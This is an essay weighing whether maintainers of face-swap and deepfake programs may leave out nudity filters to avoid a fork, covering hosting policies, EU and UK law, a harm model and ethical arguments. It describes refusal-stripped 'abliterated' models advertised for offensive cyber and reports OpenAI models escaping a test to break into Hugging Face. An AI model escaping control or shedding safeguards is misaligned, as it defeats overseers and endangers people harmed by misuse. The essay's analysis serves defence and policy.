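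GitHub's rule doesn't require a content filter. In the 2024 public consultation, recorded in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, an employee explained that general-purpose tools such as Stable Diffusion could stay, and that uncensored models for research generally could too. Maintainers can therefore leave out a filter if they don't present their program as a way to make nude pictures of real people. A filter may still help show that a project isn't meant for abuse. ReActor's developer evidently thought so when he added one after GitHub disabled his repository.

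GitHub's rule applies to forks as well as original projects, which helps a maintainer who wants to add a filter. A rival can't openly advertise an unfiltered fork on GitHub for making sexual deepfakes, and has to move to another site or describe the fork more discreetly.

One commenter complained that the rule was vague and asked what would happen if a tool "simply markets itself as something else". This is a good objection, since a careful description could protect a program that people mostly use for abuse. But such a description also makes the program harder to find for people seeking it for abuse, so the rule can reduce misuse even when developers evade it.

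During the consultation, the developer of DeepFaceLab, an early face-swap program, wrote that GitHub was going to remove the project in three days. He spoke of moving to another host and said he would offer his next face-replacement method only to "VIP customers". GitHub's staff replied that they wanted the research to stay public and offered him more time. Support staff told him to delete his links to MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes. He objected that the links led only to the site's forum, and feared that GitHub would demand more later.

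If he kept the new method for paying customers, fewer people could misuse it, but researchers couldn't inspect it or use it to train deepfake detectors. Still, the demand to delete some links was small and fair to other developers. The leaders of the deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied had complained that GitHub restricted them while tolerating a competitor with a similar link.

### How Hugging Face applies its policy

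Hugging Face's written rules are strict. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they publish anything.

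Hugging Face's enforcement is harder to understand. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that the altered model the site had removed in October was a version of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader's other "unrestricted" and "abliterated" models remained, including another version of GLM-5.3. So did a different uploader's version, which was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and which its makers said they had tested by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

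There is a reasonable distinction between an altered model and one made for attacks. Heretic's developer told Stokel-Walker the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". A researcher might need such a model, and the policy doesn't clearly forbid it. But this distinction can't explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed up. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering ready-made copies to everyone.

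Journalists have found similar gaps in the rules on sexual content. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user who had uploaded more than a dozen files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Each file was a small add-on that lets an image generator depict a particular person. Hugging Face had removed some similar files after reports a year earlier, but most of the accounts involved apparently still existed.

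The site also runs AI tools itself. Its "Spaces" are small apps that people can use in a web browser (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, letter, July 2026). AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine highly ranked image-editing models used in Spaces with one plain request to make a clothed woman in an AI-generated picture topless, and seven complied. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking what they produced.

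The researchers also monitored what people asked for, partly through Spaces they had created. They found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Those Spaces may not have attracted typical users, so the percentages may not hold for the whole site.

Users can't delete a filter that runs on Hugging Face's servers, so forking is a poor excuse for this lack of moderation. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will make such pictures, so finding the worst Spaces seems feasible. France's commissioner for children has also referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

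Some developers object to a few companies having so much power. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Stokel-Walker reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face. One commenter on GitHub's rule accused the company of being "emboldened to become authoritarian", and another thought governments should decide such questions. GitHub replied that it had invited public comments and that users could appeal against its decisions. These protections are modest because GitHub still makes the final decision. Being able to take a complete copy of their code to another host protects developers better, but it also helps people who want to distribute harmful tools.

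### Why removal makes a copy harder to find

The image-model site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, partly because of new laws and pressure from payment processors (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Users who had kept copies uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Tracing or destroying every copy of a published model is almost impossible, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

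Removal still makes a model harder to obtain. On a large host, people can search by name, see which version is popular and read other users' comments. Once the host removes a model, links in old tutorials stop working, and so do programs that download the model automatically. People then have to find a copy elsewhere and decide whether an unfamiliar file contains a virus. That may be enough to make a teenager acting on impulse give up, though it won't stop a determined abuser.

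We don't know how many people give up, because the figure of 5,000 is for models, not users. The re-uploads must have undone some of the effect of Civitai's ban, since Hugging Face is also large and easy to search. Hosts would probably achieve more by removing the same files at about the same time, though this would also make a wrong decision harder to get around.

Few people keep a copy of a forum, so an online community is more easily lost than a program that many people have copied. MrDeepFakes had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025, after a service provider withdrew and the site lost data.

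### Other places to intervene

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) draw on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology, in five roles, that help people make and spread sexual deepfakes. The table adds what an intervention could do about a face-swap program that somebody has already downloaded.

| Role | Technologies | Possible intervention | Effect on a program already downloaded |
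|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and apps or websites that run them | Filter the data, train models to refuse, check outputs | None, unless the user updates it |
| Distribution | Social networks and other places where people share pictures | Remove the pictures | It still works, but fewer people see the results |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Ban members; hide links; reject adverts and apps | It still works, but the user may find less help |
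| Infrastructure | Sites that host code and models; cloud, domain and login services | Remove files or stop serving a website | It still works, but updates may stop |
| Payment | Card companies, payment services and cryptocurrencies | Refuse payments | It still works, but selling the pictures is harder |

Commercial "nudify" websites depend on far more of these services than a home user does. In an audit of 85 such sites cited by Ding and colleagues, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services for 62, and 53 let users log in through Google. Three companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites without anyone changing an open-source program. Disrupting them would also make it harder for someone blocked by a face-swap program's filter to use a website instead.

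American lawmakers have mostly targeted individuals. Of 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. Minnesota passed another in May 2026, which applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website or program and lets people use it to nudify pictures. Someone who publishes an unfiltered fork seems to control that fork, but the maintainers of the original probably don't control it.

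### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers who supply AI in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act exempts open-source AI systems from most of its rules, but not if they are high-risk, as some systems used in hiring are, or fall under the Act's bans. The exemption also doesn't cover the transparency rules, which include marking generated pictures as artificial.

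Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as large language models. A developer who publishes one under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models are not exempt, and must also assess and reduce serious risks. A licence that forbids certain uses may no longer count as free, so a developer who adds this safeguard could have to prepare the technical documentation as well.

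People who fine-tune a model rarely acquire these duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally count as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removes this safeguard may have fewer duties than the company that added it.

The rules are stricter for anyone who turns an existing system into a high-risk one. That person becomes its provider, and the original developer is no longer responsible for that version. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the original developer must normally give the new provider information and technical help, unless the developer has clearly stated that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The rules on high-risk systems are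 not yet fully in force.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

The same regulation bans certain AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a law firm's summary. Supplying a system is illegal in either of two situations:

- Making such images is the system's intended purpose.
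- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without "significant technical modification", and its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

The second condition matters more for face-swap programs, because their developers rarely say the programs are for making nudes. The European Union lists content filters, cleaned training data and usage restrictions among the measures a provider could take. These measures must match the state of the art and either prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce it. They needn't be perfect, so the fact that someone can remove a filter is not by itself a defence for leaving it out.

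It is less clear how hard a filter must be to remove. Providers have to consider foreseeable ways of getting round their safeguards that don't require significant technical modification. A filter that users can switch off in a menu would probably be inadequate. One that they can disable by deleting two lines of code is a harder case, since a programmer would call that trivial but most users couldn't do it. The regulation also requires providers to respond to reports of circumvention, but only in ways that are reasonable given how they release the system, and it mentions open-source releases as an example. Court decisions or official guidance will have to settle what this means for a program that anyone can edit.

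The ban also leaves a gap for altered models, because it covers AI systems, and under the Act a model usually needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. A face-swap program is clearly a system, but a file on Hugging Face that adapts an image generator to depict an actress may not be. A Space that runs the file would be a system.

### Whether an unpaid maintainer is covered

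The new ban doesn't exempt volunteers, and the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned ones. However, a developer "places a system on the market" only if he supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away a face-swap program can meet this condition, but a hobbyist who posts code in his spare time probably doesn't.

It is unclear how the Act applies between these two cases. According to a passage quoted by Gagnon and colleagues, the open-source exceptions don't apply to components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". Under the Act, putting a component in an open repository isn't monetisation in itself. A maintainer who sells support or a ready-made version is therefore more likely to be subject to the Act than one who only publishes code. The same test applies to people who fork a project, so an anonymous hobbyist's unfiltered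 copy might be exempt from a ban that applies to a company's filtered original.

The ban on using such systems is also limited, because the Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A man who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home is subject to criminal law instead.

### The position in Britain

Britain makes it a crime to create or share sexual images of people without their consent, whether or not money is involved. Those offences cover the images, not the software used to make them. In June 2026 Transformer reported that Parliament had passed a ban on distributing tools for making such images, but the government had not yet brought it into force. Its effect on unpaid maintainers will depend on whether it covers only programs designed for nudification or also general programs that people misuse. The narrower ban would affect someone who advertises an "uncensored"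 fork much more than the maintainers of an ordinary face-swap program.

### Burdens on volunteers

Volunteers have good reason to dislike these rules. Without a company's lawyers, a hobbyist has to guess what "reasonable and adequate" means. Breaking one of the Act's bans can lead to a fine of up to €35 million, or more for a very large company. A regulator is unlikely to fine a hobbyist anywhere near that much, but the possibility could persuade a cautious maintainer to abandon a useful project, and people who publish anonymously will ignore it.

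The burden is limited because the commercial-activity condition probably excludes many hobbyists, and maintainers can use a free nudity detector instead of building one. The amended Act also exempts most open-source suppliers from negotiating written agreements with companies that use their components in high-risk systems. Regulators could reduce the burden further by publishing an example of an adequate filter for a small project, so that maintainers don't each have to work out what is adequate.

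A ban on open-weight models would be far more drastic. In July 2026 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta urged the US government not to impose one. They were responding to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to assist. This is a good argument against a complete ban, since defenders sometimes need a model they can run and alter themselves.

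A ban would also do little about models that people have already downloaded. Perrigo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes banning open weights and proposes a narrower measure. Governments would test every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before its release. If a test found a serious danger, the developer could still fix the model or keep it private, because nobody else would have a copy.

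## Does avoiding a split justify leaving a safeguard out?

Many hobby projects are legally free to choose whether to have a content filter. Maintainers who decide against one often say they are avoiding a split. They may believe that a fork would lead to more misuse, or they may want to protect the project and its community. The difference matters because misuse mainly hurts people outside the project, while a split mainly hurts people inside it.

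### The argument about misuse

The deepfake leader who predicted that everyone would move to a fork was making an argument about misuse. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the project adds a filter, somebody will publish a fork without it.
2. People who are likely to do harm will move to the fork.
3. The fork will lack the rules and moderators that restrain them now.
4. Therefore, the filter will increase harm.

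The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Suppose the filter stops 100 people from making sexual deepfakes, while 30 others move to the fork and make them because no moderator is watching. All three premises are true, but 70 fewer people make deepfakes than would without the filter. The maintainers also have to show that the fork would cause more harm than the filter prevents.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for any popular program, but Premise 2 is less clear. People who already ignore the project's rules can do the same harm with either version, so it matters little if they leave. The fork makes things worse if it attracts people whom the rules were restraining. Those people have less reason to leave, however, because a nudity filter doesn't affect someone who has given up on making nudes unless it blocks an innocent picture by mistake.

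Premise 3 can also be false. People who start a fork may dislike filters and still ban sexual deepfakes from their forum, since they can copy the project's rules along with its code. Someone who anonymously uploads an altered copy and never answers questions is less likely to adopt those rules.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple model shows how these premises fit together. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real project.

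Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a face-swap program if nothing discouraged them. The project's rules and moderators deter a share *d* of them, and a filter would stop a share *f* of the rest. But if the filter were added, a share *s* of the 1,000 would move to a fork with no rules and no filter, where all of them would misuse the program.

Without the filter, the share who misuse the program is 1 − *d*. With it, the share is *s* on the fork, plus (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) who stay and get past both the rules and the filter. The filter therefore reduces harm when

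*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) < 1 − *d*

which is the same as

*s* < (1 − *d*)*f* / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*))

If *d* and *f* are both 0.5, 500 people misuse the program before the maintainers add the filter. Suppose 200 people move to the fork and misuse it. Of the 800 who stay, the rules deter 400 and the filter stops another 200, so 200 still misuse the program. The total is 400, which is 100 fewer than before the filter. If 500 people move instead, the total is 625, which is 125 more than before the filter.

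The table gives the largest share of would-be misusers who can move before the filter starts to increase harm.

| Share deterred by the rules (*d*) | Weak filter (*f* = 0.2) | Medium filter (*f* = 0.5) | Strong filter (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 82% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 11% | 18% |

The misuse argument for leaving a filter out therefore depends on the project's rules already working well. If the rules deter nobody, driving people away from them can't do any harm. If they deter only 10% of would-be misusers, a medium filter is worth having unless more than 80% of all would-be misusers leave for a fork. But if the rules deter 80%, even a perfect filter increases harm when more than 20% leave.

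### Who moves, and where they could already go

In the model, the people who move are a cross-section of all would-be misusers. This assumption favours the maintainers' argument, because people who already ignore the rules are more likely to run into the filter, and so to move. When *d* and *f* are both 0.5 and 400 people move, misuse rises from 500 cases to 550 if they are a cross-section, but falls to 450 if they all come from the 500 people who were already ignoring the rules.

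The model also assumes that everyone who moves to the fork succeeds in misusing it. If a fifth of them gave up because nobody there answered their questions, the limit would rise from 33% to 45%.

On the other hand, an openly "uncensored" fork might attract people who had never thought of making sexual deepfakes. If it attracted 100 such newcomers, the limit would fall from 33% to 20%. With 250 newcomers, the filter couldn't reduce harm even if none of the original 1,000 moved.

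Unfiltered programs without rules may also exist before the maintainers decide. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 already use one. They do the same harm whether or not the project adds a filter, so only the other 800 matter to the decision, and the limit for them is still a third. If the project adds the filter and a fifth of the 800 move, total misuse falls from 600 cases to 520. An existing unfiltered program makes it easier to leave, which may raise *s*, but it also means newcomers could have found one anyway.

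Developers who say that anyone turned away by their project would use another weaken their own argument that adding a filter would increase misuse by causing a fork. If people can already escape the project's rules by switching to another project, one more fork adds little harm.

Finally, the model treats everyone as equally harmful. Someone who makes hundreds of fakes for strangers should count for more than someone who makes one, so it is better to treat *d*, *f* and *s* as shares of harm. The most prolific abusers are probably the most likely to move, but the rules were probably not restraining them anyway.

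### What a split costs, and who pays

The other argument is that a split does harm wherever misusers go. If four of a project's ten developers leave to start a fork, both groups have to review changes, prepare releases and answer questions. If somebody discovers that a malicious video can take over a user's computer, both groups have to fix the fault. They can copy each other's repairs while the two versions are similar, but this gets harder as the code diverges, and people using the version that is fixed later stay exposed for longer. A split can also end friendships and leave newcomers unsure which project to join.

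Maintainers sometimes argue both that a fork would divide the project's labour and that it would have no rules, but these arguments suit different kinds of fork. Someone who deletes the filter from each official release takes almost no labour away from the project, and their copy has no moderators. A fork started by half of the developers would duplicate much of the work, but it would have enough people to run a forum with rules. A fork that both divides much of the project's labour and has no rules is less likely than either of these.

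| Cost | Who mainly bears it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Developers | Argue, vote where the project allows it, or join either side |
| Slower security fixes | Users | Complain or switch versions |
| A weaker community | Members | Argue, stay or leave |
| Innocent pictures refused | Users | Report the mistake, remove the filter or switch versions |
| Sexual deepfakes | The people in the pictures | Seek removal or go to the police afterwards |

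People in the last row aren't part of the project, so they can't vote in it or protect themselves by leaving. Developers and users can therefore hold a vote that is fair to everyone who takes part and still ignore those with the most to lose. Maintainers could partly correct this by asking a victim support organisation to comment on a proposed filter.

A split can still do serious harm. For example, a voice-cloning program might let people who are losing their speech keep a version of their own voice. If a dispute over a safeguard made its few skilled developers give up, those people would suffer, and most of them would have had no vote either. The argument for keeping the community together is strong when outsiders depend on the project and a split would probably end the project.

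The case for leaving a safeguard out to avoid a split is weaker when the split would mainly mean extra work and hurt feelings. Developers can recover from those, and two projects can even merge again, as GCC and EGCS did. But if the missing safeguard lets someone make a fake nude picture of a woman and it spreads around her workplace, she can't make her colleagues forget it.

### "Someone else will do it"

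Maintainers who expect a fork often add that the harm will happen whatever they do. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), a Polish translation of a 1975 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who uses this excuse to accept a job developing chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone equally qualified will take it. Glover notes that the same reasoning would excuse a contract killer, but he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

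Glover's main reply is to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses on principle may make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. He can also criticise others who do it without seeming hypocritical, and spend his time on something more useful. Similarly, a respected face-swap project that adds a filter may lead people to expect one from its rivals. Glover also describes spirals, in which an effect feeds on itself, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. If two or three projects add filters, the next may find it easier to add one, and an unfiltered program may start to look suspicious.

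People also mistake a small effect on the whole problem for a small benefit. A filter that prevents 50 fakes barely changes the number of fakes online, but it matters a great deal to the 50 people who would have appeared in them. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, uses Glover's term "size illusion" for this error.

In another of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the plates end up empty. Glover argues that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, a project that makes sexual deepfakes only slightly easier to produce can share responsibility for the resulting harm if dozens of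 others do the same.

The excuse is also weaker for software than for the scientist's job. Only one person can fill the vacancy, so if the scientist takes it, his replacement doesn't. But an unfiltered official program and an unfiltered rival can exist together, and people looking for an unfiltered program are then more likely to find one.

The maintainers' argument about misuse is better than this excuse. They claim that a fork would be worse because it would have no moderators to stop misuse that their own project prevents. Glover discusses the view, which he names after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in wrongdoing even if it will happen anyway. He objects that people who act on this view may avoid doing wrong themselves but leave others worse off. If adding a filter really would lead to more sexual deepfakes, maintainers who added it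 to ease their consciences would be making this mistake.

### The duty to check a convenient prediction

If the justification depends on whether the prediction is correct, maintainers should check it. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* discusses a similar prediction by governments that sell weapons to oppressive regimes. After police in Hong Kong used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary said the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument.

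In one of Christensen's examples, an official approves an arms sale to a regime, correctly assuming that it will make no difference to the regime's victims. The available evidence would have supported this assumption, but the official never looked at it. Christensen thinks the official still seems to act wrongly. Innocent people could have suffered badly if the assumption had been false, and we don't normally expect weapons to make no difference.

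Maintainers who reject a filter because "everyone" would leave are making a convenient assumption, since it spares them the work of building the filter and the unpleasantness of defending it. Volunteers can't test that assumption as thoroughly as we expect a government to, but they can look at what happened to similar programs, ask their users, or try a filter for one release.

Christensen gives two reasons why an arms sale that seems harmless might still do damage. An extra seller can lower prices, which lets a regime buy more weapons. A well-maintained unfiltered program has a similar effect when it reduces the time and skill needed to make a fake. He also argues that arms sales can create "expressed harms", which are additional to the damage from the weapons and so remain even if another seller would have supplied them. An official project that leaves out an easy safeguard might similarly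 wrong the people in the pictures by treating their interests as unimportant, though this is harder to establish than a change in the number of fakes.

*The Morality of Substitution Intervention* examines an argument by British politicians that goes further, claiming that arming Saudi Arabia can be "morally permissible, even laudable". Maintainers who leave out a filter so that users don't move to a worse project also claim to do some good. That claim is believable only if they prevent harm by enforcing the rules that the fork would lack. A leader who sees evidence of pornography in crash logs and does nothing has a weaker claim to be the better alternative.

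### Responsibility for what users do

Other maintainers deny that they are responsible for misuse at all. One of the deepfake developers compared programmers to companies that sell paint, and Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky make the same comparison in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (2019). They agree that nobody should blame the company if a customer paints a racist sign. But they think the company could share some responsibility if one kind of spray paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and the company did nothing to discourage that use.

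They identify five features of software that affect how far responsibility extends back to its developers:

- **Closeness to the hardware.** Developers of basic components, such as the software that runs a printer, have less responsibility than developers of finished applications.
- **Risk.** The greater the foreseeable danger, the greater the responsibility.
- **Sensitivity of the data.** Software that handles private information brings more responsibility than a calculator.
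- **Control over future users, or knowledge of them.** A developer who limits who can get the software has less responsibility for its later use.
- **Purpose.** Developers of specialised software have more responsibility than developers of general tools.

All five factors suggest substantial responsibility for a face-swap program. It is a finished application with a narrow purpose, it processes people's faces, it carries an obvious risk, and anyone can download it.

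The fourth feature undermines a common excuse, that developers are less responsible when they can't control their users. The deepfake developers felt this way, but Wolf and colleagues think that releasing risky software to unknown people increases responsibility. In their example, a professor who writes a program to demonstrate a hacking technique has taken a reasonable precaution if he shows it only to a class of security professionals, but not if he posts it on a public website. By this reasoning, a lack of control over users is a reason to take more care before publishing.

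Wolf and colleagues also give the maintainers some support, since they expect responsibility to weaken as more people build on one another's work. If a stranger removes a filter and advertises the result for making nudes, most of the blame for what follows belongs to him and his users. The maintainers are much more closely connected to misuse of their own official version than to misuse of his.

These features help to decide who should take responsibility for misuse, but not what they should do about it. A maintainer could accept responsibility and still conclude that good moderators would prevent more misuse than a filter would.

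### Stallman's case against limiting use

Many developers would oppose a filter even if it caused no fork, because they believe that users should control their own computers. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, gives the best-known defence of this belief in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He mainly criticises licences that ban particular uses. He argues that a licence term against torture would fail because the states that torture people would ignore it, and their courts would dismiss any lawsuit.

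He also worries about many developers each imposing their own values. One program might forbid its use for processing meat, another only for processing pigs, and a music program might allow only rap. An operating system contains hundreds of components, so users would have to check a long list of bans before doing anything. Stallman expects most people would switch to proprietary software. His prediction resembles the deepfake leader's, except that in Stallman's, users leave free software altogether.

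Stallman adds that such restrictions would be wrong even if they worked. He compares software to a pen, which someone could use to write an order to torture a dissident. He argues that the pen's manufacturer still shouldn't control what people write.

This is a strong argument against putting filters in general-purpose components. If every library for opening or resizing pictures had its own rules on indecency, a doctor's software might fail because of a rule in code she had never heard of. The argument is much weaker against a single, visible filter in a finished face-swap program, which is less general-purpose than a text editor because it is made to put one person's face on another's body.

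Stallman distinguishes between restricting users and choosing what to build. He writes that developers have "no obligation to write any features" that particularly suit activities they disapprove of, so a maintainer could decline to write code that makes realistic nudes. It is less clear that he would accept a filter, which blocks something the program could otherwise do, because he concludes that programs must not restrict what jobs people do with them. But the free software definition allows filters that users can remove, so a developer can dislike such filters without believing that the movement's principles forbid them.

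### The Ethical Source reply

Supporters of Ethical Source give more weight to the freedom of developers, and believe people who write software should have a say in what others do with it. In his article for Stack Overflow, Widder argues that Ethical Source licences could make some harmful uses "less likely, less convenient, or more costly".

Ethical Source also offers a different way of judging a split. Coraline Ada Ehmke told Widder that open-source developers usually measure success by adoption, especially by large technology companies. She cares more about how the software affects people. By her standard, a project that lost a third of its users but greatly reduced misuse might have succeeded. The number of users still matters to some extent, because a safeguard has no effect in a project that nobody uses.

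In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Ehmke asks whether the deepfake developers' reasons for denying responsibility are "comforting fictions". The argument about misuse deserves a separate answer, because a maintainer who makes it isn't denying responsibility. They accept that the project should reduce harm but believe a filter would increase it.

Ethical Source has its own difficulty with decentralised projects, because contributors may have very different values. If 300 people wrote a program, it is unclear whose values should determine how others use it. The two movements disagree about whether users or developers should have more freedom, but neither gives the people in the pictures a say.

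### False refusals and privacy

A filter can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose users process 10,000 pictures, of which 200 are attempts to make sexual deepfakes. A filter that catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly blocks 2% of the other pictures would stop 180 attempts and 196 innocent pictures, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. A less strict setting might catch 70% of the attempts and wrongly block 0.5% of the other pictures, stopping 140 attempts and 49 innocent pictures.

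The more cautious setting could prevent more harm overall. False refusals are the most likely reason for ordinary users who obey the project's rules to leave, and if they take their tutorials and expertise with them, the fork becomes more attractive to everyone. In the model, a small reduction in *f* can be worthwhile if it produces a large reduction in *s*.

Even a perfect nudity detector can't detect consent. It would block an adult performer who wanted to put her own face on an old scene, and it would allow a fully clothed video made to humiliate someone. Maintainers should therefore describe a filter as protection against one kind of abuse, not as proof that the program is safe.

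Some deepfake developers said that restrictions would invade users' computers. Whether this is true depends on how the filter works. If the program checks a picture on the user's computer and then discards the result, nobody else learns anything. If it sends pictures or reports to the developers, it creates a serious privacy risk, particularly since some of the pictures will be intimate and legal. Under the GNU Project's definition, the freedom to run a program includes not having to communicate with its developer about it. A local filter meets that condition, and anyone can read its code to confirm that it sends nothing.

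### What a removable filter tells people

A filter can also influence people who know how to remove it. Widder and colleagues observe that the deepfake developers judged technical restrictions by whether they physically stopped people, and so overlooked how restrictions can set norms. Someone who has to delete a filter before making a fake nude can't easily claim not to have known that the developers objected. The researchers also suggest that stating what counts as harmful can build agreement, which is especially valuable in a community that could fork.

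A filter could also have the opposite effect. It might make some people curious about what it blocks, or give the project an undeserved reputation for safety. Maintainers might also moderate less because they think the filter has solved the problem. If they stopped banning people who ask for help with pornography, *d* would fall and the project could cause more harm than before.

Several deepfake developers thought that seeing more deepfakes would make people safer by teaching them not to trust videos. This is a reasonable argument for allowing political satire, which a nudity filter wouldn't prevent, but a poor one for allowing sexual deepfakes, since a picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

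### Between a compulsory filter and none

Maintainers don't have to choose between a filter that nobody can turn off and no filter at all. They have several intermediate options.

| Option | Cost to an ordinary user | What a would-be misuser has to do | Likely pressure to fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filter | A false refusal stops the work | Edit the code or find an unfiltered copy | High if mistakes are common |
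| Filter on by default, with an off switch | A false refusal means a visit to the settings | Find the switch | Low |
| Compulsory in the ready-made version, optional in the source code | Only people using the ready-made version are stuck with false refusals | Install the program from source | Low among programmers, higher among others |
| A warning that asks the user to confirm consent | An extra click | Lie | Very low |
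| Rules and moderators only | None | Avoid mentioning what the program is for | None |

An off switch weakens a filter but can still lead to less misuse than a compulsory one. In the model with *d* = 0.5, 500 people misuse the program without a filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compulsory filter drives away 40% of all would-be misusers and stops half of those who stay and aren't deterred by the rules. Misuse rises to 550 cases. Now suppose that a filter with an off switch stops only a fifth of that group, but that only 2% of would-be misusers leave, since nearly everyone can get what they want by changing a setting. Misuse falls to about 412 cases.

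A switch also handles consent better than a total ban does. An adult performer can turn the filter off for her own work without maintainers having to investigate her. But a man making a fake of his neighbour can turn it off too. Requiring people to install from source would stop more unskilled users, though only until somebody offers a ready-made copy without the filter.

Maintainers can combine these options with the rules they already have. They could use a cautious setting, ask for confirmation before anyone turns the filter off, and continue to refuse help to people making sexual deepfakes. Companies and others covered by the EU's ban on nudification tools have less choice, because a filter that users can easily switch off would probably not satisfy the ban.

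### When leaving the filter out is justified

The case for leaving a safeguard out is strongest in a small project whose moderators know most of the users. Suppose the program is so difficult that hardly anyone can use it without help, and the moderators help only people they trust. The best available filter blocks one innocent video in ten, and a group of capable developers has promised that, if the project adopts it, they will publish an unfiltered fork and help anyone who asks. If the moderators already deter 80% of misuse and the filter would stop half of the rest, adding the filter increases harm once more than 11% of would-be misusers move to the fork.

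In that situation, omission could be right even from the point of view of someone at risk of appearing in a sexual deepfake. The maintainers could honestly tell her that the filter would probably make her less safe. For this to be true, several conditions have to hold:

- The project's rules already prevent a large share of misuse, and the maintainers have better evidence for this than their own impressions.
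- The fork would attract people whom those rules restrain, or create new misusers.
- People can't already find a similar program without rules or a filter.
- A milder option, such as a default filter with an off switch, would cause the same problem.
- The maintainers continue to enforce their rules and reconsider the decision when circumstances change.

In another case, a program needs only one photograph and no training. Most people download it without visiting the forum, so the rules reach few of them. Unfiltered rivals are already available. A free detector works reasonably well, and the maintainers mainly worry that adding it would anger several contributors. Leaving the safeguard out is hard to justify in this case, even if a split is certain. The contributors can argue, leave or continue the program under another name, and their lost time is a much smaller harm than a large number of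 sexual deepfakes.

Avoiding a split can justify leaving a safeguard out when the safeguard would prevent very little harm and the split would seriously hurt people who depend on the project. The voice-cloning program could be such a case if the proposed safeguard were an audible warning that criminals could easily cut out but patients would have to hear whenever they spoke. The maintainers should then give those reasons, because wanting to avoid a split doesn't by itself explain why the community's interests should outweigh those of the people the program might harm.

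Most real maintainers will have to decide without knowing *d*, *f* or *s*. A cautious filter with an off switch is usually a sensible first step, because it gives users little reason to leave and lets the maintainers measure how many complain. If it works badly, they can remove it in the next release. The trial carries some risk, since a fork that begins as a protest may continue after the filter is removed. But leaving the filter out while waiting for better evidence exposes the people in the pictures to harm.
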